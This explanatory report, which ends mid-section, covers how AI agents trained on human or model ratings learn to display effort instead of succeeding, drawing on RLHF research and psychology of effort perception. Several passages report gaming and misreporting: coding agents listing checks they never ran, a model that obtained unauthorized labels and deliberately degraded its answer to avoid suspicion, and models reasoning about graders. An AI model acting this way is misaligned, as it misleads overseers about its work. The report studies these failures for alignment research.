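# AI agents that learn to look as if they are trying rather than succeed

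## What it means for an AI agent to look as if it is trying

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in a series of actions, such as moving a robot arm or editing a program. Developers often train agents using ratings of their work from people or other AI models. These raters usually see only part of what the agent did, so training can teach an agent to make its work look good without doing the task well.

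In an early and simple case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the robot saw a flat video image, which made it hard to tell whether the hand was around the ball or in front of it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

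### Policies, raters and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. The robot's policy was a neural network that took in observations and put out movements. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that actions followed by a high numerical reward become more frequent. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For a grasp or a backflip, somebody has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard to do well. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing one for a backflip, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one produced with human feedback.

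In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with people's choices. The policy starts by acting at random. A human rater watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to do what the reward model scores highly, and the cycle repeats with new clips. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

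The reward model gives each clip a total reward, *R*, and the method assumes that raters prefer clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The model predicts an even split when the two clips' totals are equal, and predicts that raters will choose clip A about 88 percent of the time when its total is higher by 2. Training adjusts the totals until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The researchers also allowed for a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. The reward model learns about the goal only from those choices, so if raters mistake a hovering hand for a grasp, the hovering hand gets the reward of a grasp.

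Raters also see very little of what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and DeepMind (2017) said a person has to review around 0.1 percent. For the backflip, a person spent under an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scored the rest by extrapolating from those comparisons.

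Developers of chatbots and coding agents use the same scheme on text. A human rater compares two answers, or a language model, called a model judge, does so instead. The reward may also include automatic checks. For example, a coding agent's reward might add the number of tests its program passes to a reward model's score. More of the work now happens out of the rater's sight. A person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up usually hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot used. Theorists call this condition partial observability.

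### Displays, with and without the work behind them

In this report, a display is behaviour or text that an observer takes as a sign of effort, deliberation, caution or competence, whether or not the quality is there. A robot that lifts a ball in front of the camera, for example, displays competence that it really has. Effort means steps and computation that a machine spends on a task and that could affect the result, without implying anything about how the work feels.

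Coding agents sometimes display effort in their final messages. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes messages that gave a long, uninformative list of everything the agent had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks, when the agent had left the task incomplete. A model displays deliberation when it writes that it had better reconsider, goes through two alternatives and returns to its first answer. An agent displays caution when it announces that it will be careful with a customer's files before it edits them. Each of these displays could accompany good work, but a reader can't tell from the words alone whether it did.

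Comparing the display with what happened gives four situations.

| Situation | Robot hand | Agent repairing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort that is visible | The hand closes on the ball and lifts it in view of the camera | The agent finds the fault, fixes it and shows the test that now passes |
| Real effort that fails | The fingers close, but the ball slips out | The agent searches for the fault, does not find it and reports that |
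| A display without effort | The hand hovers in front of the ball | The agent lists ten checks that it never ran |
| Success without any display | The hand grips the ball where the camera cannot see it | The agent changes the one faulty line and writes "Fixed" |

A rater who knew the outcomes could easily rank these, but one who sees only the video rates the hovering hand as high as the true grasp and above the hand that dropped the ball. The second mistake probably matters more early in training, when the policy rarely manages a real grasp and most comparisons are between two failures, because hovering is then preferred to a real attempt that failed. The rater may also give no credit at all to success that isn't obvious on video, so an agent that already does good work can gain by adding a show of it.

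### Neighbouring behaviours

The robot hand is a standard example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Most of their examples don't depend on how the work looks to an observer. In one, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot flipped the block over instead. A formula determined that reward, whereas looking as if it is trying helps an agent only when its reward depends on someone's impression of the work.

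Flattery also shapes impressions, but it is about the user, while a display of effort is about the assistant. An assistant flatters an author by praising a weak essay and displays effort by claiming to have read it three times, and it can do both in one answer. Researchers call the broader habit of pleasing someone sycophancy, and that someone need not be the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to defer to the user, one to the grader (whatever process scores the model's output) and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version leaned towards the coding style that its favoured party supposedly preferred.

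An AI system can also put on a display by deliberately doing worse than it could. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the full paper on the same research, cites a case from Anthropic's system card for its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task. It then submitted a deliberately degraded solution to make its work look honest, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

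Reward-seeking is the concept most easily confused with learning to look as if one is trying. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor watching a system in use. The definition applies whether a model treats approval as an end in itself or pursues it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Reward-seeking is also relative to the kind of task, because a model may reason about graders when it writes code but never in ordinary chat.

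An agent can seek reward without appearing to try. In one of the team's tests, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in training reasoned about the grader and answered 4, which shows no sign of hard work. An agent can also earn a high reward without seeking it. A coding model may have picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip" and be rewarded without representing a grader. Redwood Research's looser term "apparent-success-seeking", for a general tendency to produce outputs that look like success, can include such habits.

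### Selection without intention

OpenAI wrote in 2017 of policies that "trick" evaluators, and Krakovna and colleagues later wrote that the hand had learned to "fool" one. Both verbs describe the effect on the rater, but not necessarily how the policy works, because training could have produced the hovering hand without the policy representing a rater at all. Suppose the hand, moving at random, sometimes passes in front of the ball, and raters prefer those clips to ones in which it is nowhere near. The reward model learns to predict a high reward for that position, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that lead there more frequent, until the hand goes there reliably. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly attribute the fault to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm.

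*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises this account. Patterns of computation inside a network gain influence when the behaviour they cause is reinforced. If picking up trash earns reward, training strengthens whatever circuits make the system reach for nearby trash. One can call the result a motivation, but in this model the word is used to predict behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything like a belief or a desire.

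On this account, very different systems can earn the same high reward. One pursues reward for its own sake. Another, a schemer, behaves well in order to gain influence after training. A third is a collection of habits, each of which earns reward in some part of the training. All three may behave identically while a grader watches, so their behavior during training does not reveal which kind of system produced it.

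An agent may look as if it is trying out of learned habit or because it seeks reward by working out what the grader rewards, and there are arguments for expecting either. Developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a few habits are enough, and habits are also faster than reasoning about a grader. But habits don't help in an unfamiliar training task, where a system that can work out what the grader rewards will still score well, and reinforcement learning will strengthen that more general strategy. *Physics of RL* analyzes this competition in a mathematical toy model and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Redwood Research suspects that in agents already in use, most overselling comes from learned heuristics and motivated reasoning, with little active planning to mislead. That judgment is based on experience, mostly with two of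 Anthropic's Claude models, and much of the same behavior would also be consistent with a system that tries to do whatever training would have rewarded.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of deception on the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, and treats intention as a separate line of research. By that definition, the robot hand deceived its raters. Scheming, however, requires intent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes it as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda.

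A model's written reasoning is sometimes direct evidence about its intentions, as in the remark about a suspicious score. Højmark and colleagues are wary of relying on such remarks because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, and what it writes often does not correspond clearly to what it does. They prefer a counterfactual test: change what the model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

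### Two claims and the evidence for each

People who say that an agent only looks as if it is trying usually mean both that its display of effort doesn't improve the result and that it learned the display because raters rewarded it. Either claim can be true without the other. Raters may reward an agent for writing out a check of a calculation, and the check may also catch errors. A model may also pick up phrases from human text, before any rater sees its output, that suggest effort but don't improve the result.

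Work can look good but be poor for other reasons. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls output that is good only in ways somebody might check "Potemkin work" and attributes it to systems that care about scoring well. The essay also acknowledges that a model may lack the skill for tasks on which it never got useful feedback, or may not try very hard at them.

Even behaviour that clearly comes from a learned reward may not result from a rater's mistake. Christiano and colleagues found this in the game Pong, using comparisons generated from the true game reward. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to very long rallies. This happened because the reward model had generalised badly from too narrow a sample, not because a rater had been impressed by long rallies.

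The robot hand supports both claims. Hovering does nothing to lift a ball, and the trick stopped working once raters could judge depth. But OpenAI described the case in only a few lines and an animation, with no success rates and no comparison run in which training continued without the white lines. The case is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but we can't infer much from it about how often the mechanism operates.

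Experiments on human observers can establish whether people give credit for visible work when the result is the same. If they do, AI systems could learn to exploit this during training, but that doesn't show that any have. Formal models derive what training would favour under stated assumptions about what raters see and believe. Only training experiments can directly test whether systems learn to exploit credit for visible work, by changing what the grader sees or rewards and checking whether the display of effort grows. Ordinary scores are a poor guide in such experiments. In some of the controlled tests in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, the usual performance measure held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut, such as appearing safe only in test-like situations, became more common.

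Researchers can address the first claim with measurements inside a model. These can show when an answer is already fixed, and so which reasoning text no longer affects it, but not why the model keeps writing. Records of agents at work come closest to the conditions users face. An investigator can compare an agent's report with its log and count the checks the agent claimed to have run but didn't, though the log seldom includes the training history that would explain these false claims.

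## How observers infer goals, effort and ability from behaviour

The people who rated OpenAI's robot hand had to judge what it was doing, and how well, only from movements on a screen. People make the same kind of judgment about each other. When they see a woman running towards a bus stop, they infer that she wants to catch the bus. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for this ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to an agent from its behaviour. Their mathematical models of it help to explain which behaviour makes an agent seem to be trying, and when that impression is wrong.

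### From action back to goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter, or she may just be erratic. They propose that an onlooker chooses between these explanations by assuming that people take a roughly efficient route to what they want. The onlooker asks which goal would have made the action sensible. The theory is called inverse planning because this reverses the process of planning, which works from a goal to an action.

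The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The last term is the prior, or how likely each goal seemed before the agent moved. The term before it is the likelihood, or how probable these actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every possible goal and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

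To get the likelihood, Baker and colleagues calculate the cost of each route to a goal and assume that agents usually, but not always, take the one with the lower cost. A parameter β sets how reliably they do so. Suppose an agent walks around a wall that has a gap in it. To reach goal B, going around takes 11 steps and going through the gap takes 8. To reach goal A, going around takes 10 and going through takes 11. If agents choose a route with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta \times \text{cost}}$, where cost is the number of steps, and β is 1, an agent heading for B would go around about 5 percent of the time, and one heading for A about 73 percent. An observer who initially thought the two goals equally likely should be 94 percent sure of A after seeing the agent go around. If β is 0.5, which makes the agent less reliable, the observer should be only 77 percent sure.

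Baker and colleagues tested the theory on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three labelled goals. The researchers told them that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species heading for one of the goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid, a dot that went around it left people undecided between A and B. When the wall had a gap, the same movement made them doubt B, because a dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut. People therefore compared the movement with what else the dot could have done, which a rater can't do without seeing the alternatives.

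The best-fitting version of the model allowed the dot to change its goal now and then. Its predictions correlated 0.97 with people's ratings, but a crude rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, 16 people judged what the dot's goal had been earlier on its path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. The two accounts differ mainly when the latest steps are ambiguous. At one such point, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour, whereas under the crude rule the two are about equally likely. Inverse planning better describes how people interpret a whole path, but a clip one or two seconds long, like those Christiano and colleagues showed their raters, gives people much less path to use.

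Observers of the mazes also had an easier task than people who rate AI systems. They could see every wall, the dot left a trail, and the experimenters gave them a list of possible goals, which did not include "looking as if it is going to A". An observer using Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a goal they have never considered, so a rater who only asks whether a robot is reaching for the ball or for something else will take a hand hovering in front of the ball as good evidence that the robot is reaching for it.

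### Motivation, ability and difficulty

A goal explains where an agent is heading but not how much it cares about getting there. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that people answer this second question by treating others as if they weighed rewards against costs. The utility of a plan is

$$U = R - C$$

where *R* is the reward the agent expects from the outcome and *C* is the cost it expects from the actions. An agent picks the plan with the highest utility and does nothing if every plan would cost more than it brings. Costs and rewards are subjective, so the same walk may be cheap for one person and expensive for another. The theory describes people's intuitions about behaviour. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues are explicit that it is not an account of how people really act, and that utility theory often fails as one.

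The effort someone makes to get something sets a lower limit on how much they want it. *What's worth the effort*, by Liu, Ullman and colleagues, gives the example of a person who walks to a coffee shop. If she walks five miles, she must want coffee enough to make the walk worthwhile, but if she walks only ten feet, she might want it badly or hardly at all.

Failure to act is harder to interpret. *Not so innocent* (Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2013) describes a neighbour, Sally, who sees a child in a grocery store trying to get a package down from a high shelf and doesn't help. People will probably judge her less harshly if she is 4'11" than if she plays college basketball.

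Some invented numbers show why. Suppose the reward Sally would get from helping lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, so that an observer's first estimate is 5. Reaching the shelf costs her 2 if she is tall and 6 if she is short, and she helps only if the reward is greater than the cost. The observer's estimate of how much she wants to help then becomes:

| | Sally fetches the package | Sally does nothing |
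|---|---|---|
| She is tall (cost 2) | 6 | 1 |
| She is short (cost 6) | 8 | 3 |

Doing nothing reflects very badly on Sally if she is tall, and much less so if she is short. Suppose the observer is on the telephone with someone in the store and doesn't know how tall she is. A short Sally would do nothing 60 percent of the time and a tall one 20 percent, so if the observer first thought the two equally likely, learning that she did nothing raises the probability that she is short to 75 percent. An observer who already knew that she values helping at 5 could be certain that she is short. If the observer doesn't know how high the shelf is, an unusually high shelf explains her inaction just as well as her being short. To tell these explanations apart, the observer needs another comparison, such as whether other customers can reach the shelf.

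An agent may fail because it didn't care, because it wasn't able, or because the task was hard, and evidence against any of these explanations makes the others more likely. If a coding agent returns an unfinished program with a long list of things it says it tried, the user is less likely to think it didn't bother and more likely to think the bug was hard, whether or not the agent tried them.

Readers may also misjudge how much effort an answer took. In the table, an observer who believes that an act of help took an effort of 6 when it took 2 will put the helper's motivation at 8 instead of 6. Five pages of careful-sounding analysis would take a person most of a day and a language model perhaps a minute. Someone who assumes the model worked as hard as a person would have will credit it with dedication that the pages aren't evidence of.

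### What infants and toddlers infer

Part of this reasoning appears before children can talk. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues had an adult hand toys to infants. Sometimes the adult was unwilling to hand over a toy, and teased the child with it or played with it herself, for instance. At other times she was unable to, for instance because she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, such as reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling. They didn't get the toy in either case, so they were responding to more than the result. Six-month-olds showed no sign of telling the cases apart.

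Six-month-olds seem to expect agents to avoid unnecessary effort. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested 60 of them in three experiments. In one, 20 infants watched an animated ball jump over tall barriers until their attention flagged. The ball then faced a very low barrier and cleared it with either a low jump or a needlessly high one. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.4, even though they had already seen the high jump many times. Researchers take longer looking as a sign that an event was unexpected. The infants even expected efficiency from a ball that had earlier jumped high for no reason.

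Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants also infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it will make to reach it. Eighty ten-month-olds watched a circle that could visit either of two other characters. For one, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. For the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a tall one. It visited both equally often, with the same cheerful noises and in jumps of the same duration, so the only difference was how high it would jump for each. The barriers then disappeared and the circle went to one of the two. Infants looked longer when it chose the character it had made less effort to reach (28.4 seconds against 21.8). They showed the same pattern when the barriers were replaced with ramps of different steepness (30.9 seconds against 27.1) and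 with gaps of different widths (23.1 against 17.5). Of the several computational models Liu and colleagues compared, only one with general notions of cost and reward accounted for both these results and earlier findings.

In the conference version of the work, Liu and colleagues report that the average effect in the ramp experiment came from infants who first saw the agent choose the character it had made less effort to reach. Infants who saw the other choice first looked at both choices for almost exactly the same time.

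A more serious problem for the theory is that infants of the same age don't always expect agents to choose what is best for them. *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 24 ten-month-olds each. In one, a character that had always chosen, for example, a banana over a strawberry could then choose between one banana and three. Infants looked longer when it took the three, as if they found that choice odd. In the others, the character could get identical bananas by jumping a high wall or a low one, and the infants showed no reliable expectation that it would jump the low one. They may use a narrower rule than the full calculus, such as "it worked harder for that, so it wants that more", which is enough to give an agent credit for a show of hard work.

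Liu and colleagues also leave open whether infants take mental effort into account at all, because their experiments used physical obstacles, whose difficulty anyone can see. A reader judging how hard a chatbot thought can see only what it wrote.

Toddlers use effort to judge ability as well as desire. In the 2013 experiments by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, two puppets each made a toy play the same song. One succeeded at the first press, while the other needed six to eight attempts and stopped to study the button. When asked which puppet they would rather play with, 15 of the 16 toddlers who chose picked the one that succeeded at once. The other puppet's visible effort counted against it, though the researchers note that it was also slower, so the toddlers may have been reacting to the delay.

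In a second experiment, a parent asked both puppets for help with the toy, and both refused. Two-year-olds still preferred the more competent puppet, by 12 to 4, but three-year-olds split evenly. The 2015 journal article, *Not So Innocent*, separates two questions that this choice had combined, which puppet children prefer and which they think is nicer. After the refusals, children still preferred the more competent puppet but inferred that the less competent one was nicer, since refusing is worse when helping would have been easy.

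By the age of five, children can infer inability from a choice alone. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment with two puppets, one that liked crackers more than cookies and one that liked them equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took the cookies. Neither had tried to climb, but when the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't, children picked the one that preferred crackers, which had a reason to climb and hadn't done so.

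Visible effort raises an observer's estimate of how much an agent wants something, but it can lower their estimate of the agent's ability. An agent that wants to seem both keen and able therefore can't simply show more struggle. It is a separate empirical question whether adults still rate a finished product more highly when they have seen the labour that went into it.

### Handicaps chosen for an audience

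The agents in these experiments act as if nobody were watching, but real people sometimes choose what to do knowing that others will judge them. A student who stays up late before an exam can blame a bad grade on tiredness, and a good grade will look more impressive. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping* (Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg, 2026) presents a formal model of it with three parties: an actor, a naive observer who takes the handicap at face value, and a sophisticated observer who knows that the actor chose it.

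The actor has competence *c* and faces a task of difficulty *d*. A handicap leaves only a fraction γ of the competence usable, so γ = 1 means no handicap. The chance of success is

$$P(\text{success} \mid c, \gamma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k((\gamma c - d) - b)}}$$

where *k* sets how sharply the chance rises with usable competence and *b* shifts the curve. The naive observer sees the outcome and the handicap, and works back to competence by Bayes' rule:

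$$P(c \mid \text{outcome}, \gamma) \propto P(\text{outcome} \mid c, \gamma)\, P(c)$$

The actor anticipates this. For each possible handicap, the actor works out how competent the naive observer will think it is, on average, and how likely it is to succeed. It weights the two by how much it cares about each and tends to choose the handicap with the higher total. The sophisticated observer models that choice, so it can learn about the actor's competence from the handicap before seeing the result. This observer replaces *P(c)* with *P(c | γ)*, the probability of each level of competence given that the actor chose this handicap. The actor could in principle anticipate the sophisticated observer too, and so on without end, but Xiang and colleagues stop after one step.

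Two experiments with 200 people each tested the model using an imaginary game show. Contestants answer 20 general knowledge questions and pass if at least 8 of the graded answers are right. Before seeing the questions, a contestant may choose a handicap, in which the show grades only a random 10 of the answers. This makes passing harder without saving any work. The judges learn how many answers counted and whether the contestant passed, but not the score. Each participant rated four contestants as a naive judge, then decided for contestants of varying ability whether to take the handicap, and finally rated the same four again, knowing that contestants could choose. The contestants wanted to look competent in Experiment 1 and to pass in Experiment 2.

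The naive judges gave these average ratings of competence, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Result | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with 10 answers graded | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Passed with 20 answers graded | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| Failed with 10 answers graded | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| Failed with 20 answers graded | 16.9 | 18.0 |

The handicap improved the impression whatever the result, and it roughly doubled the rating of a contestant who failed. But it can turn a pass into a fail. With the values that Xiang and colleagues fitted, a contestant who gets half the questions right passes about 97 percent of the time without the handicap, when 20 answers are graded, and about 7 percent of the time with it, when 10 are. A contestant who gets 90 percent right is almost certain to pass without the handicap and still passes nine times in ten with it, while one who gets 20 percent right almost certainly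 fails either way. A contestant who only wants to look good should therefore take the handicap if very weak or very strong, and decline it otherwise. Participants in Experiment 1 followed this U-shaped pattern. When the aim was to pass, they mostly declined the handicap, though their choices still formed a shallower U. Two rival models, in which contestants avoid revealing their ability or hide it only when it is low, did not reproduce the curves.

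Once the judges knew that contestants could choose, they lowered their rating of the handicapped contestant who failed, by 3.4 points in Experiment 1 and 7.0 in Experiment 2. The model predicted a drop, and this was a fair test because Xiang and colleagues had fitted the model only to the contestants' choices. The small drops left the contestant at about 31 and 29, still well above the 17 and 18 that naive judges gave to someone who failed without a handicap, so knowing about the tactic removed only part of its benefit. The experiment may understate how far people would revise their opinion, since the sliders in the last round started from each participant's earlier answers.

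The tactic can also backfire. Xiang and colleagues applied their model to a 1995 experiment by Rhodewalt and colleagues, in which people judged writers of cartoon captions after hearing recordings of them at work. Some writers made excuses, saying that they weren't trying hard, were anxious, or were sleepy from their medication. When the judges expected their ratings to stay private, they rated these writers lower than those who made no excuses. When they expected to explain their ratings in person, they marked down only the writers who blamed a lack of effort, which people can control. The model reproduces this pattern, but Xiang and colleagues set its parameters by hand and decided which judges to treat as naive, so the fit is only weak evidence for the model.

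In the game show experiment, the judges knew that the handicap was real and exactly how large it was, whereas in the caption experiment they had only the writers' claims about a handicap. Someone reading a coding agent's report that a missing file kept it from running the tests is usually in a position closer to that of the caption judges.

### When a sign of sincerity spreads

The sophisticated judge's correction applies to any behaviour that observers treat as a good sign. Suppose a rater reads the work of a system that answers mathematical questions. Half the attempts are sincere, in the sense that the system is working towards a right answer, and half only aim to resemble such work. The system visibly checks its calculation in 80 percent of the sincere attempts and in 20 percent of the insincere ones. On seeing a check, the rater should believe that the attempt is sincere with probability

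$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Raters prefer answers that show checks, and training makes higher-rated behaviour more common. If visible checking becomes more common in insincere attempts and nothing else changes, an observer who sees checks should be less confident that the attempt is sincere.

| Insincere attempts with a visible check | Correct belief in sincerity after seeing a check | Belief of a rater who does not relearn |
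|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 60% | 57% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% |

In the last row, the check is equally common in both kinds of attempt, so it no longer helps a rater tell them apart. Out of 100 attempts, 80 now contain a check. A rater who still uses the old likelihoods expects 64 of those 80 to be sincere, but only 40 are.

The same rater is unfair to sincere work that shows no check. Under the old figures, an attempt without a check has a 20 percent chance of being sincere. Under the new figures the chance is 50 percent, but the rater still marks it down. This pushes sincere agents to add a visible check too, even when their answer is plainly right.

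Relearning takes information that raters often lack. Xiang and colleagues told their participants that contestants could choose the handicap. A rater of AI output has to discover the equivalent fact by finding out, for a reasonable number of answers, which attempts were sincere or at least which answers were right. Collecting new comparisons alone is not enough. If people still trust checks when they compare the new answers, the reward model will again learn to score checks highly.

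### What a display costs

In the example, nothing stops insincere attempts from copying the check. The economist Michael Spence studied what could stop this kind of copying in his work on job markets in the 1970s. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. In Spence's model a degree can tell them something even if studying teaches nothing useful, provided that it is harder for less productive people to get. If *B* is the advantage that the signal brings, it separates the two types when

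$$C_{\text{able}} < B < C_{\text{less able}}$$

so that it is worth its cost to one type and not to the other. If both types face the same cost, either both find the signal worth sending or neither does, and the employer learns nothing from it.

Saying that an agent only looks as if it is trying can mean that its display of effort does not help with the task, or that the display is poor evidence about the agent. Spence's model is another reason to keep these claims separate. In the model, a degree is reliable evidence of a worker's ability even though it does not make the worker more productive. A display that does help with the task can still be poor evidence if insincere agents perform it as often as sincere ones.

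The game-show handicap is an odd signal by this standard. It hardly lowers the chance of passing for very weak and very strong contestants, but it removes nearly all of that chance for middling ones. Choosing it therefore distinguishes the very weak and the very strong from the middling, but not from each other. Judges need the result to tell the weak from the strong, which is why sophisticated judges gave somewhat less credit for the handicap when the contestant failed.

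A language model uses about the same amount of computation to write "I checked this twice" whether or not it checked anything. Longer displays of effort take more computation, but the increase is the same for sincere and insincere systems, so a flat penalty on length would make both write less without making the remaining text more informative. Readers learned what careful prose indicates about a writer from people, who need time and usually some knowledge of the subject to produce it. That experience is a bad guide to a system that can produce such prose without taking care.

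Some outputs are harder to fake than others. If a test failed before a repair and passes after it, and the reader can rerun it, that result is hard to produce without repairing something. An agent could still write a test that passes trivially, so the difficulty of faking depends on what the reader inspects. Audits can put false claims at a disadvantage even when they are as easy to write as true ones, because only false claims risk a penalty. Suppose falsely claiming to have done a check adds 1 point to an agent's score, and an auditor catches one such claim in ten and cancels the point. False claims then lower the agent's score on average only if the penalty for being caught is more than 9 points.

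## Do people credit visible work when the result is the same?

To test whether people credit visible work, an experimenter has to keep the result the same and change only what observers see or hear about the work behind it. Psychologists ran such experiments with poems, paintings and travel websites before anyone ran them with chatbots.

### Poems, paintings and travel websites

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt proposed in 2004 that people judge how good a thing is partly by how much effort they think went into it, a tendency called the effort heuristic. In three experiments, summarised in Wikipedia's article *Effort heuristic*, the researchers varied how much effort seemed to have gone into a poem, some paintings, and some medieval arms and armor. Participants rated the same poem or painting more highly when they had heard that it took longer to make.

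The finding has only partly held up. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments with people recruited online and found the effect for paintings but not for the poem. A second, revised attempt with the poem gave mixed results. The effect also depends on what people believe makes the work good. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led participants to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Only the first group took hard work as a sign of quality.

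In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments in which people used simulated travel and dating websites. Some people got their results at once, while others waited as the site showed its work, for example by listing the airlines it was searching. The results were identical, but people valued the service more when they had watched the search, and they sometimes preferred a slower site to an instant one.

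In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that people valued a flight-search service more when it showed them the search, but the number of sites it really searched made no difference. The display increased how much people valued the service across waits of 10 to 60 seconds, though they tended to value it less as the wait grew. These participants were judging a service, however, and someone can enjoy watching a search without believing that it found better flights.

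### Moral credit for hard work

People also give moral credit for effort that achieves nothing extra. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 participants, on paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. In the sixth, participants read about two factory workers, Justin and Mark. Both make about six widgets an hour, 96 percent of which work, so each produces $23.04 worth of goods. Both work as fast as they can, but Justin finds the work easy and Mark finds it hard.

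Participants rated Mark the better person, by 0.42 standard deviations on "core goodness" (traits such as honesty) and 0.76 on "value commitment" (traits such as dedication). In other studies in the series, the effect was 0.38 in France, 0.60 in the United States and 0.71 in South Korea.

Tissot and Roth, in *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, repeated the widget study in Germany and Mexico. It was a registered report, which means that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. Celniker reviewed the results, and Fillon (2025), in *Are people who exert more effort in a task seen as more moral?*, recommended the finished paper. The 682 people in the final sample gave these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

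| Trait | Mark (finds the work hard) | Justin (finds it easy) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core goodness | 5.23 | 4.95 | 0.31 |
| Value commitment | 5.72 | 5.48 | 0.23 |
| Warmth | 4.69 | 4.43 | 0.22 |
| Competence | 5.23 | 6.12 | −0.57 |

The moral effect was real but mostly smaller than in the original study, and the competence penalty was about twice as large as any of the benefits. That penalty is consistent with Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' experiments, in which toddlers preferred the puppet that worked the toy on the first press. Participants rated the two men's widgets as equally good. German participants would have paid the men about the same, and Mexican participants would have paid Mark slightly less.

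Someone who rates AI output usually has to say which answer is better, not which assistant is more virtuous, so moral credit can affect training only if it affects that judgment. In the widget study, it didn't affect ratings of quality. The participants also knew how hard each man worked, whereas a reader of AI output has to guess. Tissot and Roth excluded anyone who didn't rate Mark's effort as higher than Justin's, so their figures cover only people who had noticed the difference. *See me, judge me, pay me*, a later paper on the same effect, notes that the evidence up to that point came only from stories about men, mostly at work.

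### The same chatbot answer, streamed or all at once

The best evidence on AI answers comes from compar:IA, a website where the French Ministry of Culture lets the public compare chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or call it a tie. Normally the answers stream, meaning the text appears on screen as the model writes it.

In 2026, the platform accidentally ran a randomised experiment on whether it matters that people watch an answer unfold. In March, it began storing the models' first answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the software chose at random, separately for each model, whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one. The developers wanted the replays to look like streaming, so their code released the stored text in about fifteen pieces with short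 pauses. But a flaw in the server cut a pause short whenever the other model produced some text. Half of the replays took 0.3 seconds or less, while the median fresh answer took 4.3 seconds.

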